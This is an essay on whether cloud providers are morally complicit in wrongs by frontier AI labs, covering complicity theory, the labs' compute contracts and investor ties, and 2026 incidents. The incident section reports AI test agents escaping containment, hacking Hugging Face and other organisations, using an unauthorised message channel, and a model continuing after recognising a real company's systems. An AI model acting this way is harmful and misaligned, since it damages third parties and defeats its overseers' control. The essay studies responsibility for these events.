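# Cloud providers and complicity in frontier AI development

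## What is complicity, and who can be complicit?

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The usual examples are small, such as a friend who lends a burglar a van, but people also accuse companies of complicity when customers use their products to do wrong. The question of complicity also arises for cloud computing companies, which supply the computing power that leading AI laboratories use to build their models.

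A *hyperscaler* is a company that runs data centres on the largest scale and rents out their capacity, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *Training compute* is the computing power used to create a model, as distinct from the computing power used to run the finished model for customers. A company can be both a hyperscaler and a frontier lab, as Google is when it rents out data centres and also trains its own models. If Google did wrong in training one of those models, it would be the wrongdoer rather than the wrongdoer's supplier.

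Suppose a hyperscaler rents a cluster (many thousands of AI chips wired to work as one machine) to a frontier lab for six months. The hyperscaler powers and cools the machines and bills the lab monthly, but has no say in what the lab trains. Halfway through, the lab's engineers report that the model has started reaching computers outside its test environment and ask for a pause to fix the containment. The lab's managers refuse because they want to release before a competitor does. A week later, the model breaks into a hospital's scheduling system and wipes it, and several patients miss treatment they needed.

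The case is fictional, and we assume that the lab acted wrongly, which someone would have to show in a real dispute. It may be true both that the hyperscaler only rented out computers and that the wrongdoing could not have happened without them, but neither fact settles whether the hyperscaler is complicit.

### Principals, secondary agents and co-principals

In this case, the lab is the *principal*, the agent who commits the wrong. The *principal wrong* is the wrongful act or risk-taking, here the lab's decision to continue without working containment. That decision would have been reckless even if the hospital had escaped harm. The hyperscaler is at most a *secondary agent*, one whose own act contributes to the principal's wrong.

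The vocabulary of complicity comes from criminal law. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) explains that in Anglo-American law, a person who intentionally aids or encourages a crime becomes liable for that crime even though someone else, the principal, committed it. Complicity is the basis for that liability, not a separate crime. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) describes the relation in non-legal terms. Principals and accomplices both change what happens in the world, but accomplices do so through principals, by affecting the difference that principals make.

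*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) gives probably the most detailed account of the ways someone can be involved in another's wrong. One of its main cases concerns humanitarian organisations that worked in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by people who had carried out the genocide. These organisations resemble cloud providers in that they supplied something useful to people whose conduct they did not direct.

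In their précis of the book for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or at least potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Agents who literally cooperate in a wrong are more than complicit. They are *co-principals*, who commit it jointly and each bear full responsibility for it. Causally inert involvement, such as pardoning a wrong wholly in the past, falls short of complicity.

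The hyperscaler would be a co-principal if its executives had agreed with the lab's managers to run the model without containment. It would not be complicit if it only heard about the hospital afterwards and did nothing, though it might be open to criticism on other grounds.

Profiting from a wrong does not by itself contribute to it. Gardner sets aside the case of multinational companies that take advantage of cheap infrastructure built by slave labour. He allows that they may well do wrong, but says they compound an earlier wrong rather than help to bring it about. Similarly, the fees a hyperscaler collects from a lab may be evidence of its motives, but if the hyperscaler contributed to the lab's recklessness, it did so by providing the machines.

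Complicity also differs from vicarious responsibility, though Gardner thinks people sometimes confuse the two. Bazargan-Forward's examples of vicarious responsibility are a parent who answers for a child and a commanding officer who answers for subordinates. Such a person is liable because of a formal relationship and may have done nothing wrong, whereas a secondary agent answers for its own contribution. A hyperscaler must therefore have done something to be complicit, and is not complicit merely because the lab is its customer or because it owns shares in the lab.

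### What a claim of complicity has to show

Someone who accuses the hyperscaler of complicity needs four things:

1. a principal wrong;
2. a contribution to that wrong, or participation in it;
3. some knowledge, on the hyperscaler's part, of what it was contributing to;
4. enough freedom to have refused.

Lepora and Goodin take the first for granted and divide the rest a little differently. In the book's fifth chapter, they say complicity requires at least a contribution that is "neither involuntary nor accidental", by someone who knows both that their act contributes and that the act it contributes to is wrong. Culpable ignorance, meaning not knowing what one ought to have found out, can take the place of either kind of knowledge.

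In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply this minimum to a fertility clinic that advertises "add-ons", extra procedures with little or no good evidence behind them. The clinic's board encourages doctors to use them routinely. Stanbury and colleagues first ask whether there is anything to be complicit in, and conclude that there is, because add-ons cost money and can cause physical and psychological harm. They next ask whether the doctor knows this, and a doctor who works there and offers the procedures almost certainly does. They last ask how much the doctor contributes, and conclude that it is a good deal, because most add-ons can reach a patient only through a doctor. A colleague who never offers add-ons but keeps quiet about them is instead acquiescing, which Stanbury and colleagues define as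 knowing about a problem and allowing it without causally contributing to it.

Anyone who accuses a hyperscaler of complicity has to name something the lab did and say why it was wrong. Saying only that the hyperscaler is complicit "in AI" does not yet accuse it of anything. People who make the accusation publicly often rush through this step.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a secondary agent complicit in a wrong. Causal accounts require the agent to contribute causally to the wrong, though Lepora and Goodin allow that contribution to be merely potential. Participation accounts, of which Christopher Kutz's is the best known, hold that agents are complicit when they intend to do their part in what a group does together, even if that part makes no difference to the result.

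Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz conflates contributing to a project with participating in it. In their view, one participates from the inside and contributes from the outside. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door has contributed to the troop's project without joining the troop. Their other example, which is closer to a commercial lease, is a country that lends warships to a country at war without joining the war or coming under a joint command. Renting out a cluster looks like this outside kind of contribution. The hyperscaler could still be complicit, because Lepora and Goodin's minimum standard for complicity requires only an outside contribution.

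In law, too, a person can be an accomplice without acting together with the wrongdoer. Bazargan-Forward imagines a bystander with a grudge against a bank who sees robbers at work there, notices a patrol car approaching, and pretends to need help so that the police never reach the scene. She is an accessory to the robbery even though the robbers don't know she exists.

In the hospital case, the hyperscaler knows that its machines contribute to the training, because it rented the training cluster to the lab. It may not know the other relevant fact, that the lab is training recklessly, since the engineers' report may never have left the lab. If it doesn't know, it is complicit only if it ought to have found out.

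Some accounts of complicity require more than knowledge. Lepora and Goodin hold that a person is complicit if they voluntarily sign a cheque, foreseeing that the recipient will spend the money on weapons and kill people with them. Their opponents would also require the signer to intend the killings to succeed. Bazargan-Forward finds the same split in legal writing, where some require a purpose that the crime succeed, others accept knowledge, and a third group would let the requirement vary with the crime. The disagreement matters a great deal for suppliers, who seldom want their customers to do wrong but sometimes know that their customers are doing it.

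How much blame a contributor deserves depends partly on how freely it acted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint knowingly contributes to the robbery. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of online reading notes on the book, counts her as complicit but blameless. One could instead say that she is not complicit, since her contribution was hardly voluntary. The choice of label seems to make little practical difference. A hyperscaler under commercial pressure is freer than the teller, because it can still refuse to supply a lab even if it would lose its largest customer. It is less free to refuse if a government has ordered it to supply the lab, or if it has signed a lease that it cannot lawfully end, though it chose to sign the lease.

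### Complicity, blame, liability and overall wrongness

Suppose the hyperscaler does learn of the engineers' report but keeps the cluster running for two more days because the lab's safety staff need the machines to trace where the model has been. The managers also continue the training during those two days. The hyperscaler is complicit, because it has knowingly and freely contributed to a reckless act, but it may also have done the right thing.

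Lepora and Goodin hold that complicit contribution is wrong in itself, yet can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to some greater good. These claims are consistent if "wrong in itself" means *pro tanto* wrong, so that complicity counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. In a review of the book for *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013), Slim cites Oskar Schindler, who consorted with Nazis and contributed to their war effort while protecting many Jews from the Holocaust. Slim quotes the book's conclusion that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation".

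Blame has the same two levels. Stanbury and colleagues hold that a complicit agent is always *pro tanto* blameworthy, which leaves open whether it is blameworthy all things considered. The agent always has, in Lepora and Goodin's phrase, a case to answer. Stanbury and colleagues add that the answer must be meaningful, such as challenging the situation, reducing one's own part in it, or at least declaring and justifying that part. The hyperscaler with the two-day delay has such an answer, but one that kept the cluster running because the rental income was good does not.

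Not everybody separates complicity from blame. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues that performing the contributing action that makes someone an accomplice is always morally blameworthy. If he means *pro tanto* blame, which other considerations can outweigh, he agrees with Lepora and Goodin. If he means blame overall, then either Schindler was to blame for what he did or he was not an accomplice. Both seem harder to accept than the view that Schindler was complicit and acted rightly.

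An act can also be wrong overall without deserving much blame. If the hyperscaler had misjudged the balance in those two days, when it had little time and poor information, keeping the machines on might have been the wrong choice but not a very blameworthy one.

Legal liability is a separate question. In English law, an accomplice must intentionally assist, encourage or cause the offence and must intend that the principal commit it (Child and Ormerod 2021, *Chapter 12 Summary*). A hyperscaler that knew of the lab's recklessness and merely kept renting it compute might easily meet Lepora and Goodin's minimum for complicity without meeting this legal definition. There may also be no offence to assist, since a reckless training run can be seriously wrong without being a crime.

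A recent American ruling shows how a technology supplier's legal liability can differ from its moral complicity. The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) said that the Chinese government had persecuted them for their religious beliefs, and that Cisco had enabled this by developing surveillance technology that the authorities could use to identify and apprehend them. The Court ruled against them in June 2026. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026), the Court held that federal courts may not create new private rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not extend to aiding and abetting. Both holdings concern which claims courts may hear, so they don't change whether Cisco was morally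 complicit.

Mellema (2011), in *Legal versus Moral Complicity*, compares legal and moral complicity across five areas of criminal law and concludes that moral complicity is broader in all of them. Some of his examples would not persuade a causal theorist. He imagines a woman who bakes her brother a cake and praises him for a murder he has already committed. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this is condoning, which is complicity only if it contributes to some wrong. There are also people who are legally liable but not morally complicit, as in cases of vicarious liability. It seems safer to say that legal and moral complicity overlap and that neither contains the other. An argument about the moral complicity of cloud providers can therefore use legal examples without having to follow criminal or civil law.

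### Companies as moral agents

Such an argument also assumes that a company itself can bear moral responsibility, beyond that of the people who work there. This is open to dispute. *Complicity at a distance*, an article on complicity in Central and Eastern European literature, notes that corporations often escape sanction for their part in abuses because the law ties accountability to individual intention and does not treat corporations as having intentions.

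International practice, by contrast, treats companies as capable of complicity. In 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights created a mandate to clarify what "complicity" implies for transnational corporations, and the resulting report to the UN Human Rights Council treats avoiding complicity as part of a corporate responsibility to respect human rights. The United Nations Guiding Principles on business and human rights apply to every business enterprise, whatever its size or sector, and expressly create no new obligations in international law. They treat companies as having a responsibility, though not necessarily a legal one.

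This sort of practice doesn't prove that companies are moral agents. But Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions for complicity don't require the hyperscaler to share the lab's purpose, so doubts about corporate intentions matter less than they would on a participation account. The hyperscaler must be able to know things and to decline business, and companies ordinarily behave as if they can do both. Readers who still doubt this can apply the reasoning to the executives who approved the lease. Most of it still holds, but when one employee knows about the lab's recklessness and another signs the renewal, there may be no single person who both knew and contributed.

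## What do cloud providers supply to AI labs, and on what terms?

In the hospital case, the hyperscaler rented out a cluster, kept it running and billed for it monthly. Real cloud providers do this for frontier labs too, but many also own shares in the lab, sell its models to their own customers, or help design the machines it trains on. A provider with these other ties may contribute more to what the lab does than one that only rents out and runs a cluster, and it usually has more to gain from it.

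### What a lab rents

Labs mainly rent AI chips from cloud providers. Many clouds offer graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD. Google also designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. Anthropic uses chips from all four companies, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or a broken machine can hold up all the others. Providers therefore supply chips already wired together, along with storage, electricity and cooling, in a building that their staff guard and maintain. They also replace failed hardware, and their support engineers help the lab work out why a job keeps crashing.

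The lab decides how to use the machines. Its staff choose the training data and the model's design, start and stop training, pick the safety tests, and decide whether to release the model. Anthropic also decides which supplier's chips do which work. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building, which assigns jobs to different chips across its cloud providers to keep costs down and reduce its dependence on any one supplier.

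Some newer arrangements leave out the hyperscalers, though a company other than the lab still usually runs the data centre. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and pays other companies to house and run them in dedicated data centres. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that the first of these opened in 2026 and that Fluidstack provides development and operations services. Anthropic still buys very little outright. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure as a whole.

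### Anthropic's contracts

Much of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from the filings for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that American law requires before such a sale, to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic had promised Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing a week later, raising the Google figure to $121.3 billion and leaving the other two unchanged.

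Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less with Google or Amazon, it pays them the difference. It can leave either contract only if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Microsoft's terms are slightly looser, since Anthropic can also drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which lists each supplier's exit terms. Broadcom, a chip company that leases TPUs to Anthropic for about $161.2 billion, has the strictest terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, neither company can cancel those leases unless the other defaults. Anthropic's lease with SpaceX is much easier to end.

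Suppose Anthropic stopped a training run for a month because its safety staff were worried about the model. If its spending with Google were already close to the contractual minimum, the pause would barely reduce what it paid Google. As a supplier of computing power, Google would therefore have little financial reason to want the training to continue. Anthropic would have more reason, because it would be paying for idle chips.

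The contracts also commit both sides early. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so a provider has often signed before the lab has designed the model that will run on the machines. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute when demand exceeded its contracted capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic said this currently costs much more than long contracts do.

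Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending, or $5.93 billion, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27%, and free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, accounted for the rest, at most $640 million. In the first half of 2025, serving paying customers accounted for up to 44%, so this share has fallen even as revenue has grown.

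The 66% is an estimate, and it overstates the share of compute used strictly for training because it includes employees using Claude at work. Still, a provider that rents to Anthropic can hardly claim that it is only helping the lab answer customers' questions. It also can't easily claim that some of its chips do no training, because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it.

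### Why the published totals differ

Journalists have published very different totals for Anthropic's spending commitments, partly because Anthropic left the overall figure blank in the October filing and didn't supply it until November. The latest total, from a 10 November amendment, is $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Most of the totals below count different things.

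| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Minimum purchase commitments at 30 June 2026, without equipment leases |
| $321.4 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Leases signed by 30 June that had not yet started |
| $518 billion | CNA | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, from a confidential draft of the filing |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimate for later TPU capacity |
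| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | The outlet's own sum of the named deals, which mixes minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Infobae | Purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | Observer | Purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 10 November |

The two November totals leave out the later TPU capacity, which Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031 at a cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. They also include money that Anthropic may never have to pay. Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* similarly cautions that MarketWatch's $807 billion estimate combines fixed commitments with merely possible spending.

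Forlini describes the $417 billion within her total as a deal that Anthropic signed with various providers on 31 December 2025, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, following Bloomberg, describes it as the amount Anthropic has committed since the end of 2025. Bloomberg's version seems more likely, because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at the end of that year were only $54.6 billion.

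These totals don't show how much any one provider has contributed. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together account for $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion by Sean's calculation. Much of the rest will go to Broadcom, SpaceX and smaller companies. Most of the capacity also has not been delivered yet. A promise of machines for 2031 may help a lab now, for instance by reassuring its investors, but it contributes less than the machines themselves would. Someone who accuses Google of complicity in a 2026 training run should therefore look at what Google had delivered by then.

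### Investors, distributors and rivals

Anthropic describes its cloud providers in the filing as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". They are its main suppliers of compute as well.

Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Microsoft has also invested. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, Amazon's stake of close to 11% was worth about $159 billion, and the nearly 10% held by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth about $149 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Bloomberg's October estimates of the stakes were lower, at roughly 9% for Amazon, excluding its convertible notes (loans it can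 swap for shares), and at least 6.6% for Google. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap.

These stakes give the providers little formal control. Amazon and Alphabet hold non-voting shares. Observer reports that under the structure Anthropic proposed for the IPO, its seven co-founders would control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, while a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect most of the board. Neither provider could use its votes to force or stop a reckless training run. But investors can have influence in other ways. If Google's performance targets reward fast growth, for example, the promise of another $20 billion gives Anthropic a reason to grow fast.

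The providers also help to pay for what they sell. Anthropic can borrow up to another $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Broadcom has also guaranteed debt that a separate company raised to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Critics call such arrangements "circular deals", because the money that companies put into the lab comes back to them. The critics mostly worry about a financial bubble, but the deals also matter for complicity, because if Google lends Anthropic the money to rent Google's chips, it has supplied both the chips and the money.

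Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude. A business can buy access through its existing cloud account, and the cloud provider collects the payment, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. In 2023 such sales brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue, but by the first half of 2026 they brought in 48%. The fee was about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic spends part of what it receives on compute, some of it from Amazon, and if these sales raise Anthropic's value, Amazon's shares in the company gain value too.

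The minimum payment protects Google's rent during the month-long pause, but if the pause delayed a model that customers were waiting for, Google would collect fewer resale fees and its shares in the lab might fall in value. An investor can still favour caution, since a disaster would also hurt the share price, but it has a financial interest in how quickly the lab moves.

But all three providers build or sell AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic told investors that the providers might favour their own models and "prioritize their own compute needs". It also said that depending on a few partners could lead to conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". Its business could suffer, it said, if suppliers reduced its access, changed its price or ended it. Moving its work to other providers would be slow and expensive.

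These warnings are weak evidence that any provider is likely to cut Anthropic off, because lawyers put almost anything that could go wrong into a section on risks, and Anthropic's runs to 93 pages. But the conflict of interest the warnings describe is real, and a provider with a safety concern would find it hard to convince anyone that it was acting in good faith, even if it was. If Google learned of reckless training at Anthropic and withheld its chips, Anthropic could say that Google was using safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor. Competition authorities, who have already taken an interest in these partnerships, might agree. If Google kept supplying the chips, its critics could say that it was protecting an investment worth $149 billion.

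### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has postponed its own stock market listing until at least 2027, so outsiders know its contracts mainly from company announcements and press reports. Microsoft has long been its closest supplier. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of the new for-profit company, a share that later funding rounds have presumably diluted. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which is more than five times Anthropic's minimum purchase commitment with Microsoft.

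Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue and holds a licence to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Unlike an ordinary supplier of compute or an ordinary shareholder, Microsoft can put OpenAI's models into its own products, so when it supplies the compute to train a model, it is helping to make something that it will itself use and sell.

AI labs also pay large sums back to cloud providers. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (what it spends to deliver its products) and close to half of its $34 billion in overall costs went to Microsoft. The source is a small newsletter, so the exact figures need some caution.

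Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened Microsoft's exclusive rights in stages. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute contracts. In April 2026 Microsoft's licence from OpenAI stopped being exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through other clouds. OpenAI was already buying compute from other providers by then. It reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, and in November 2025 it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI and Amazon enlarged that contract in February 2026, when Amazon also agreed to invest in OpenAI. Amazon now supplies and invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other and with Amazon's own models.

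### Three types of supplier

The contracts suggest three types of relationship between a provider and a lab. The same provider can have a different type of relationship with each lab it supplies, so classifying relationships works better than classifying companies.

An *arm's-length lessor* rents capacity to a lab on commercial terms and has no other significant tie to it, such as a meaningful ownership stake or a licence to its models. It would offer much the same machines to another customer. Lambda, a smaller cloud company that has agreed to rent about $41.3 billion of Nvidia GPU capacity to Anthropic, seems to fit. Oracle comes fairly close in its dealings with OpenAI, although CNA names it among the companies due to share the costs of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project. A lease can be at arm's length even if it is very large or the customer can't cancel it.

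An *investor-supplier* rents out capacity and also has a financial interest in the lab's success, usually through shares or convertible notes. Google is an investor-supplier to Anthropic, and Microsoft is one to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft's interest in OpenAI is much stronger than its interest in Anthropic, given the licence and the share of revenue. Resale fees alone probably shouldn't make a lessor an investor-supplier, since shops earn money from the goods they stock without investing in the manufacturer.

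A *technical partner* designs chips or clusters together with the lab, so that the lab's needs shape the hardware. Ordinary technical support doesn't count, and neither does selling a chip that the provider designed by itself. The clearest case is Amazon's work with Anthropic, which said in 2024 that its engineers were working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, on future generations of Trainium chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic plans to secure up to one million Google TPUs by 2026* reports that Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary training partner and cloud provider", and that Anthropic uses a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips across several American data centres through a project named Rainier. In 2020, Microsoft announced a similar collaboration, a supercomputer it had built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use.

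A relationship can belong to the last two types at once, as Amazon's with Anthropic does. They are still worth separating because investing in a lab and doing engineering work for it involve a provider in different ways. A provider can own a tenth of a lab without knowing how the lab trains its models, or have its engineers spend a year building the lab's cluster without owning any shares. The hyperscaler in the hospital case had neither tie, so it was an arm's-length lessor.

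## What wrong could a provider be complicit in?

A provider can be complicit only in a wrong that someone else commits. Suppose the lab in the hospital case had taken every reasonable precaution and the model had still got out. The patients would have suffered the same harm, but the lab would have done no wrong for the hyperscaler to be complicit in. Bazargan-Forward calls this kind of liability *derivative*, because it depends on the principal's own.

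There are at least four candidates for the principal wrong: a particular harmful incident, reckless training or release of a model, deliberate misuse by the lab or its customers, and social harm that builds up without any one party acting wrongly.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An AI agent is a model that acts on a computer by itself to pursue a goal.) OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had tried to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway and searched other companies' systems for help with their test tasks. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes an independent investigation by the research institute METR, which found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging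 Face over six days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred". In late May, one of its teams had seen agents going online without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios. OpenAI dealt with a related security problem in early July and then resumed the tests.

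OpenAI also hadn't applied to these tests the safeguards it uses for released models, or the software it used to monitor models' reasoning in much of its other work. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for similar cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) as much as a failure of security.

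Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases, and on 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests used an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on, while a newer one stopped.

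Anthropic says either company could have prevented the breaches, or made them less likely, with better checks and monitoring. It also says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is not quite an admission of fault, since Anthropic presents this approach as part of a practice of reviewing failures without assigning blame.

Neither company said in its post which cloud provider's machines ran the tests. Both labs buy computing power from several suppliers, so nobody can assume that Microsoft's machines ran OpenAI's tests or that Amazon's ran Anthropic's. Anyone who accuses a particular provider of complicity in these incidents would first have to show that its machines ran the tests.

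One AI cloud company, Modal, appears in accounts of the OpenAI incident as an outside party whose service the agents misused. A Modal customer had set up an interface that let anyone on the internet run code, and an agent used it. Modal said that its own platform had not been breached, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Modal's machines may have contributed to the attack, but only by accident, and Lepora and Goodin's minimum for complicity excludes accidental contributions.

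### Who is the principal when an AI system acts unbidden?

No human at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. McCabe notes in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that AI models from several developers have hacked companies and government websites without the developers' knowledge. One might conclude that these incidents caused harm but had no principal wrongdoer.

The AI agents themselves may have been the principals, but whether any AI system is a moral agent remains disputed. Some of the reasoning that OpenAI published looks moral. Certain agents declined to join the attack because it was "clearly unethical", and another noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised before going ahead. But a model can produce such text without being a moral agent. Even if these agents were moral agents, OpenAI would still have to answer for how it trained, tested and supervised them.

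It therefore makes more sense to look for the principal wrong in what the lab did. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that the user of an AI agent sets the goal and leaves the agent to choose the means. They point out that the law doesn't make people answer for everything their human agents or machines do. People's legal responsibility depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. The same test seems reasonable for moral responsibility. OpenAI didn't choose the break-in, but it chose the task and the safeguards, and it decided to resume testing in July.

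The lab's fault could be recklessness or negligence. Someone is *reckless* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligent* if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed. The managers in the hospital case were reckless, because they had read the engineers' report. OpenAI's conduct looks more like negligence. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July security problem didn't know that agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, although another team had already seen it happen.

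Negligence can be enough for a principal wrong. If the hospital lab's managers had never seen the report because the lab had no procedure for passing on such warnings, the patients would still have a complaint against the lab, though perhaps a weaker one, since nobody would have knowingly put them at risk.

OpenAI could reply that nobody could have foreseen what its agents did. Reed and colleagues cite Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. This defence is fair for the particular flaws, some of which were previously unknown. It is weaker for the general danger that agents would get online and misbehave, because OpenAI had already seen them get online. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time, so a charge of negligence still needs argument. Other labs will find it harder to claim surprise now that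 OpenAI has publicly called the incident a "warning shot".

### Reckless training and release

A lab that takes reckless risks wrongs the people it endangers, even if no incident occurs. Reckless training is also a wrong that a cloud provider could contribute to through its lease, which supports months of work rather than a single incident.

Nearly everything a frontier lab does carries some risk, so an accuser has to show that a particular risk was unjustified. The July tests had a respectable purpose. OpenAI says it ran them to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need before release, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own tests. If OpenAI did wrong, it was probably in how it ran the tests. For example, the lack of monitoring is hard to excuse because OpenAI already had monitoring software and used it elsewhere.

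Reckless release differs from reckless training in that the provider often keeps contributing afterwards, because cloud machines have to run the released model for customers. A provider that didn't know the training was reckless may learn, a month after release, that the model is dangerous. If it then keeps running the model, it contributes to the lab's continuing wrong with more knowledge than it had during training.

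### Can one be complicit in recklessness or negligence?

Neither the lab nor the hyperscaler in the hospital case intended the harm. It may seem odd to call someone an accomplice to something nobody meant to happen.

Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, describes a pistol team's coach who chooses a practice area that she knows is very close to a footpath. One of her students, who also knows the danger, accidentally shoots and kills a passer-by. Kadish argues that if the student is guilty of manslaughter, so is the coach, because she intentionally helped him do the dangerous thing that caused the death. Neither of them had to intend the death. By the same reasoning, a hyperscaler that knows a lab is training without containment, and keeps supplying it, intentionally helps with a reckless act.

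A helper who knows only that the principal *may* act recklessly is a harder case. Moriarty, a legal scholar, calls it "compound recklessness" when one person's recklessness helps another commit a reckless offence. He notes that convicting the person who recklessly provided the means raises a special problem that convicting the person who committed the offence does not.

Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer whom Kadish discusses, thinks such a helper is not an accomplice. He imagines a father who gives his son the car keys to fetch petrol, realising that the boy may go joyriding. The son does so and drives recklessly. Williams would not convict the father of complicity in reckless driving, because the father merely failed to prevent the offence, and because he was reckless in looking after the keys, not in driving.

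Kadish rejects both. Handing over the keys provided the means for the offence, which is more than failing to prevent it. And an accomplice never performs the principal's act, just as someone who hands a weapon to an attacker doesn't strike the blow. Kadish's test is whether the accomplice's fault is equivalent to the fault that the offence requires. If the father knew that his son was an inept driver who took wild risks, he recklessly endangered the same people his son did. He may deserve less blame than the son, but Kadish thinks this should reduce his sentence rather than excuse him.

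Kadish finds three reasons for the law's usual requirement that an accomplice intend to help. The first is to ensure that the accomplice is as culpable as the offence requires, a concern his reply to Williams addresses for offences of recklessness. The second is to protect ordinary business, because people would find it hard to trade if they had to worry about what every customer might do. The third is an ethic of individualism, under which people are, with limited exceptions, not responsible for what others do. Kadish concludes that this ethic is the real basis for the requirement, and that it is open to moral challenge. He doesn't propose changing the law, partly because he thinks America already overuses criminal punishment.

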